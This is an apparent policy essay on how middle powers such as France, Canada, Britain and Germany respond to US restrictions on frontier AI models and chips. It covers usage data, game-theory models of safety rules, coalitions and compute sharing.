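On 26 June, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers, whom officials approved individually, according to The Next Web (2026). It released the models publicly on 9 July, after further testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that OpenAI had needed permission. OpenAI nevertheless limited the initial release, though it said it did not prefer this approach.

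Unlike the chip rules, these measures concerned what models can do, and they raised some standards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the US government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. This helped American evaluators, and users abroad got a slightly better-protected model.

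But the order set no conditions for foreign buyers to meet. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), but British users lost the model along with everyone else. In the formula above, q represents this kind of loss of supply, which a middle power cannot prevent by behaving well.

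### How other governments responded

France acted fastest. On 16 June its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would adopt a tool based on Mistral's models, and said France could not rely on the goodwill of partners. *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, by Bergen and Nussbaum, reports this and also quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, on the danger of relying too heavily on certain models. Politicians in Finland and Germany made similar points.

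*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, reacted by criticising Britain's approach for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. An American order about an unsafe model thus led to an argument for less attention to safety in Britain. This is only one politician's view, but it shows how a supply shock can weaken support for regulation even if no law changes.

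Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a workshop held five days after the order, found that the wider international reaction had the same emphasis, focusing mostly on America's "kill switch" and much less on the dangerous capabilities that had supposedly led to its use. Middle powers already tended to see catastrophic risks as remote, and the cut-off made dependence look like the more urgent problem.

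Several of these plans predated the cut-off. The European Commission had published its package on technological sovereignty on 3 June, nine days before the order. Mistral was already talking to investors about a higher valuation. France can hardly have chosen and prepared a tool for its civil service in four days, so the cut-off probably affected the timing of Lecornu's announcement more than the decision itself.

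### Did buyers turn to Chinese models?

Usage data should be better evidence than speeches. *Quantitative Analysis*, an independent blog post from July 2026, concludes that Anthropic lost customers to GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The data came from OpenRouter, a platform developers use to send requests to many companies' models. The table groups the post's figures, in percent of tokens processed each week.

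| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| GLM | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Others | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

Anthropic's share fell by about three percentage points after the cut-off, but the five Chinese developers' combined share also fell, from 67.6 to 65.8 percent. Much of GLM's share therefore seems to have come from other Chinese companies. Some of the "others" may also be Chinese, which would make the total Chinese share roughly flat or slightly higher, but in either case there was no large shift to Chinese models as a group.

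GLM-5.2 also came out on 16 June, four days after the order, at about a tenth of Fable's price. A cheap and capable new model would have gained users that week anyway. Although Anthropic's share of the platform's traffic fell, its own traffic rose from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week, before Fable's release, to 5.6 trillion in the last week of June, when Fable was unavailable. The platform's total traffic grew from about 24 trillion to 32 trillion tokens over the same period.

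The figures have no breakdown by country, so they can't show whether French or Indian developers behaved differently from American ones. OpenRouter's users are also unusual because they chose a platform that makes switching easy. A ministry or a bank with a long contract would take much longer to switch, and its traffic mostly wouldn't appear in this data.

The longer trend suggests that buyers choose Chinese open models for their price. These models rose from 1.2 percent of OpenRouter usage in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30 percent in 2025, as ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reports, and this was well before anyone had cut off access to a model. Fortune (2026) says buyers in many developing countries see them as a good compromise between price and performance.

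American companies also moved to Chinese models, though they had much less reason to fear an order against foreigners. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) puts the Chinese share of their usage on OpenRouter at about 60 percent in July 2026, up from less than 10 percent a year earlier. If companies that Washington was not trying to exclude shifted this much, fear of exclusion can't be the main reason for the shift worldwide.

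Buyers have not given up on closed models either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that use of both open and closed models grew after the January 2025 release of DeepSeek's R1, and that many users still pay several times the price of an open model for a closed one. In the formula's terms, the alternative is improving, but V is still well above A for many customers.

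### Evidence from chip controls and satellites

The best statistical evidence that restrictions push people towards alternatives comes from China. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers copied open language-model projects on GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The gap was widest around controls on advanced chips.

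This fits the idea that losing access makes open models more attractive, but it doesn't transfer easily to middle powers. The United States was trying to hold China back permanently, while it cut off its allies for less than three weeks. China also had large AI companies ready to supply open models. Copying a project takes seconds, so the number of copies shows interest more than dependence. Chinese policy was also promoting open models over the same period.

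Satellite navigation is a closer precedent for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its long alliance with Washington. Galileo offered its first services only in 2016, so the main response to the June cut-off could also take years to appear. The count of sovereign AI projects stops in mid-2026, too early to include a response that slow.

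### What buyers give up when they leave

If a country replaces American models, the effect on safety depends on what it uses instead. In a British and American test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the safeguards on Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. It completed a simulated 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' filters, so an ordinary customer would have found those models harder to misuse. Anthropic later added a better filter to Fable, but no supplier can do that for a model that users have already downloaded.

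The evidence on national models is mixed. Independent graders rated Mistral's safety practices poorly, but EU law imposes duties on it that no American export rule does. Cohere, whose chief AI officer reported "huge" interest after the cut-off, has published a safety framework. A customer that moves from Anthropic to either company avoids Washington's conditions but is still subject to others.

On current evidence, US conditions on access to chips and models have clearly changed security practice and business ties in the Gulf and helped to change the law in Malaysia. They have had almost no effect on how middle powers test models, mainly because the US has hardly asked them to change their testing. Unreliable supply could plausibly cause harm, and governments clearly believe it does, but the usage data from June show little harm so far.

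The Stanford memo raises the possibility that the United States could guarantee access to frontier models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. It lists as obstacles that many governments don't trust American guarantees, and that safety commitments about catastrophic risks mean little to countries more worried about jobs and growth. The trade also looks most realistic for countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Both would have reason to doubt an American guarantee, since Indian users lost Fable in June and Brazil joined the list of countries needing chip licences in November.

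## Cooperation among middle powers in place of competition

A middle power that bargains alone mostly has to accept Washington's terms for chips and models. Several middle powers bargaining together might get better terms, and they could also agree not to undercut each other on safety. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney called for "building coalitions that work", one issue at a time, in his January 2026 Davos speech (quoted in Hague, 2026). Canada, Germany, Britain and the EU have started building such coalitions, but they have found it much easier to share computers than to agree on common safety rules.

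### Why a common rule can be easier to keep

In the earlier data-centre example, each of the two countries did better by dropping its safety rule, whatever the other did. A promise to keep the rules would not be enough on its own, because a country that broke it would get 10 instead of 9. The penalty for breaking the promise would have to be more than 1.

But a common rule can be worth more than two separate ones. Suppose developers can pass one set of tests and then sell in both countries, and this raises the value of the rule from 4 to 7 as long as both countries keep it. The data centre is still worth 10. Each cell gives country A's expected payoff first.

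| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 12, 12 | 4, 10 |
| **A drops the rule** | 10, 4 | 5, 5 |

Each country now prefers the high standard if the other keeps it (12 rather than 10) and the low one if the other doesn't (5 rather than 4). Game theorists call this an assurance game. If A thinks B will keep the high standard with probability p, keeping it is worth 12p + 4(1 − p) to A and dropping it is worth 10p + 5(1 − p). Keeping it is better for A whenever p is above 1/3, so A needs only moderate confidence in B. Published test results and incident reports could provide that confidence without any penalties for dropping the standard.

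Real governments may not be playing either game. If safety rules hardly affect where companies build, a large market can keep its rule even when other countries don't adopt it. A common rule then helps small countries most, because a developer might skip a market of 5 million people to avoid a test, but would be less likely to skip the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, which together have about 760 million.

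### If the United States stays outside

Suppose the United States has no such rule and wins the data centre from any country that does. If A and B both keep their rule, they get 7 each. If only one drops it, that country has an even chance against the United States and can expect 5. If both drop it, each has a one-in-three chance and can expect about 3.3. Keeping the rule is still the better choice, because there is less investment left to win by dropping it. The agreement is worth less than before but is no harder to sustain.

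American retaliation would do more damage. If a tariff or a loss of access to models lowers the payoff by 3 for each country that has the rule, each gets only 4 when both keep it, and either can get 5 by dropping it alone. Both then drop the rule and end up with 3.3, less than if they had both kept it.

The Trump administration opposes global agreements on AI. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke of rejecting global governance in pursuit of "real AI sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The summit's declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", while the first summit's declaration, in 2023, focused heavily on safety (MeriTalk).

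The United States also leads its own coalition, the supply-chain alliance Pax Silica, whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that countries default to such frameworks when middle powers haven't built one. In June nearly three dozen countries signed a Pax Silica declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation (MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026)). In the table's terms, these governments are assuring each other that they will choose the low standard. The declaration is probably easy to ignore, but it gives ministers who already doubt that other countries will choose the high standard another reason to delay choosing it themselves.

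The United States has a safety agreement with six of its own companies, but no middle power is a party to it. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026), but *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that Washington is considering giving it legal force.

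The accord also puts no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing on safety would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, but if the labs coordinated their pace, it would fall to 4.1 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption at the high end of Gan's range, so the comparison between the two policies is more useful than the risk levels themselves.

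### Shared computers and a shared champion

Canada has been the most active in building alliances. On 14 February 2026 it signed a declaration with Germany on working together on AI computing, research and talent. The two countries also launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance because they want to work with trusted partners to rely less on foreign technology. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) names LawZero as a possible safety partner. LawZero is a Canadian non-profit, founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, that works on AI that is safe by design.

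By November, Canada and Germany had announced that they would invest in LawZero and support Cohere after its merger with the German company Aleph Alpha (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships*, 2026). Their ministers also discussed common AI standards in Berlin but set no new funding terms or deadlines (EconoTimes, *Solomon’s Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus*, 2026).

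The merger could affect safety rules more than the declarations do. In 2023 Germany resisted regulatory obligations for foundation models, partly at the urging of Aleph Alpha, then its national champion. Two governments that back the same company have no reason to loosen their rules to help one national champion beat another. But both now have an interest in protecting the company, so it can lobby both of them.

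The Canada-EU summit in Montréal on 29 and 30 October launched a broader "Alliance for the Future". Xinhua's *Canada-EU summit closes with launch of "Alliance for the Future"* (2026) reports more than 20 initiatives, a finished digital trade agreement and Carney's hope that Canada will become the EU's first associate member. Canada and the European Union (2026) promised in their joint statement to coordinate more closely in the G7 and G20, which could help a British proposal in either forum.

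At the summit, Canada joined the EU's network of 14 supercomputers. Canadian researchers and businesses will be able to apply to use JUPITER, a powerful machine in Germany. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, is open to linking Canada's planned C$890 million machine to the network (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*).

Middle powers that share a computing network could require a safety test before they grant anyone a large block of computing time. A start-up couldn't avoid the test by applying through another member country, so no member would lose projects to a laxer one. Sharing computers without such a condition doesn't by itself raise safety standards.

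### Recognising each other's tests

Under mutual recognition, a test that one country's institute accepts would also count in the others. The Future Society estimated that external evaluation of a very large model costs about €410,000. If ten countries each required their own evaluation, the developer would pay about €4.1 million. With full recognition, it would pay for only one. Savings like this could make a common rule worth more than separate ones.

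If countries accepted each other's safety tests, developers could choose the most lenient tester, as shipowners once chose the flag of the most lenient country. To prevent this, countries would need a minimum test and the right to check each other's work. They would also lose some of the benefit of independent evaluators finding different flaws. A sensible compromise would be to accept each other's standard tests and let each institute add its own in local languages.

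No middle powers appear to have agreed yet to recognise each other's AI safety test results. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025) mentions future mutual recognition, but only of digital credentials. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April that the country would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes that Britain and Canada combine their expertise and standards, though mainly to get AI into use faster. The international network of institutes develops shared testing methods, but a British result still has no automatic legal force in Canada.

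### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
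- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the labs, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also quoted a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though it called this highly uncertain. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

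The second and third guardrails resemble duties that the EU already imposes on the most capable models and that Australia plans to introduce. A compact could therefore extend existing requirements to more countries. But none of the four guardrails specifies a test result that should stop a model's release.

Britain plans to seek this agreement before it passes its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). That is reasonable for a country that wants high standards only if others keep them, but if every government waits, none will act. Britain could instead pass a law that takes effect once several other countries adopt similar duties, just as many treaties enter into force only after enough states have ratified them.

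In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China to take part. Both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so parts of the compact could be cut late in negotiations, as happened to the text on autonomous weapons in Geneva. A smaller group of willing countries could agree on more, but it would leave out every country with a frontier developer.

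### Supply-chain pressure and a treaty

Some middle powers control technology that frontier developers need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use. Together, the Netherlands and South Korea could threaten to slow deliveries unless American developers accepted outside tests.

They are unlikely to use their influence this way. A government with one strong bargaining chip will probably want access to models or relief from tariffs before it asks for tests abroad. The threat would also be costly to carry out, because the suppliers earn a great deal from American customers.

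The boldest proposal comes from Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign against superintelligence. They want middle powers to help halt the most dangerous AI development through an international treaty. Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, says the plan involves threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He credits them with being honest about what a halt would take, but he thinks no diverse group of governments would agree to it, because they couldn't back out and any member could gain a lot by defecting. If the plan needed ten countries and each had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping to the treaty, the chance that all ten would is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

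### Leicht's case against trying to steer the frontier

Leicht objects to this treaty and argues more generally that middle powers cannot steer AI development in the United States and China, and that safety advocates harm their own cause by asking them to try.

He accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is an effective tool. But he expects developers to ask the US government for help whenever a duty becomes a real burden, and he doubts that the code achieves much more than California's law. He thinks rules that use access to a consumer market to change companies' behaviour abroad work best when few politicians are paying attention, as with the EU's data protection law, and that AI is now too prominent for that. He also dismisses the call for AI "red lines" at the United Nations, because he thinks no American government would let other countries dictate how it handles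 AI.

Leicht thinks the harm is to safety advocates' reputation. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as "European-style", while governments elsewhere see a movement that wants them to spend scarce bargaining power on a global mission. He would rather advocates helped middle powers defend themselves against criminals using AI, protect their workers from losing income to foreign AI companies, and write better national strategies. He would accept this even if it made governments less interested in safety regulation.

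The EU's experience is partial evidence against Leicht's prediction. Its duties on general-purpose models survived both American criticism and the Digital Omnibus, and the main American developers still sell there. But the prediction concerns duties that really hurt developers, so a harder test will come if the AI Office orders one to withdraw a profitable model.

Middle powers can build the testing and reporting systems that a later agreement would need. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. If the United States and China then wanted to restrict some kind of training, they would need agreed tests, a way to report incidents and evaluators acceptable to both. Australia's experience supports this view. About two months after learning of the Medicare breach, its government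 announced duties much like those already in EU law.

This machinery also avoids Leicht's main objection, because Washington can choose to adopt a useful test even if it refuses to accept foreign red lines. The American and British institutes have already tested models together. AISI's findings have led OpenAI and Anthropic to fix flaws in their products without any British law requiring it. The skills used in testing also help protect banks and hospitals, which is the kind of work Leicht recommends.

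China is the biggest difficulty for this plan. AISI works closely with American developers and the American institute, so the Chinese government might not trust its results. An institute in Singapore or Brazil might be more acceptable to both sides, but it would have less experience with the most capable models.

### When pooling makes sense

Governments could also pool their money to train a frontier model. In their October 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue that the right strategy depends on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", their term for how far the best systems are ahead of open or cheap alternatives.

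The two variables give four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. Leading labs stop others from copying their models, and the United States has the means and motive to restrict access. According to the paper, a position in the supply chain is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most.

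Applied to pooling, the two variables point to different joint projects:

| Progress | Gap | What is most worth pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Bargaining power, since a joint model would be valuable but would struggle to keep up |
| Slow | Large | A joint frontier model, since there is time to catch up and a reward for doing so |
| Fast | Small | Computing to run and test other people's models, since a joint model would soon be out of date |
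| Slow | Small | Mainly standards and tests, since cheap models are good enough |

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking ability. But progress is currently fast. The length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so closed models can handle tasks about two to three times as long. This favours middle powers sharing computers, tests and bargaining power over training a joint frontier model.

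### Would a pooled model add a close competitor?

Leicht complains that safety advocates have hesitated to support European computing and frontier models for fear of creating "another party to the AI race". Only a competitor near the leaders raises the risk at the frontier, so the fear is misplaced for most national projects. It is more reasonable for a pooled project, because that is the kind of middle-power program most likely to come near the leaders.

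JUPITER shows that computing would not rule it out. The machine has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. If each averaged 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly 40 percent of its peak speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take

10^26 / (24,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 10.4 million seconds, or about 120 days.

Europe's researchers would be unlikely to give up their best supercomputer for four months, but several governments could buy a similar one. South Korea alone plans to spend more public money on its frontier project than a single frontier training run is projected to cost in late 2027. Matching the leaders would be much harder than paying for one run, because they also have experienced research teams and constantly train new models.

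Pooling would reduce the number of competitors, but that would not offset this risk. If five national projects far behind the frontier merged into one that came close to the second-placed developer, the frontier race would become more dangerous, because the separate projects had not affected it. The risk is greatest when progress is slow and the gap is large, which is also when a joint model is most worth building.

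The members could reduce the danger by agreeing on safety conditions before training starts. They could let an outside institute test the model, decide which results would stop the project, and require several governments to approve any release. These conditions would be easier to agree on early, because once the members had spent billions of dollars and fallen behind schedule, each government would have a strong reason to release the model anyway.
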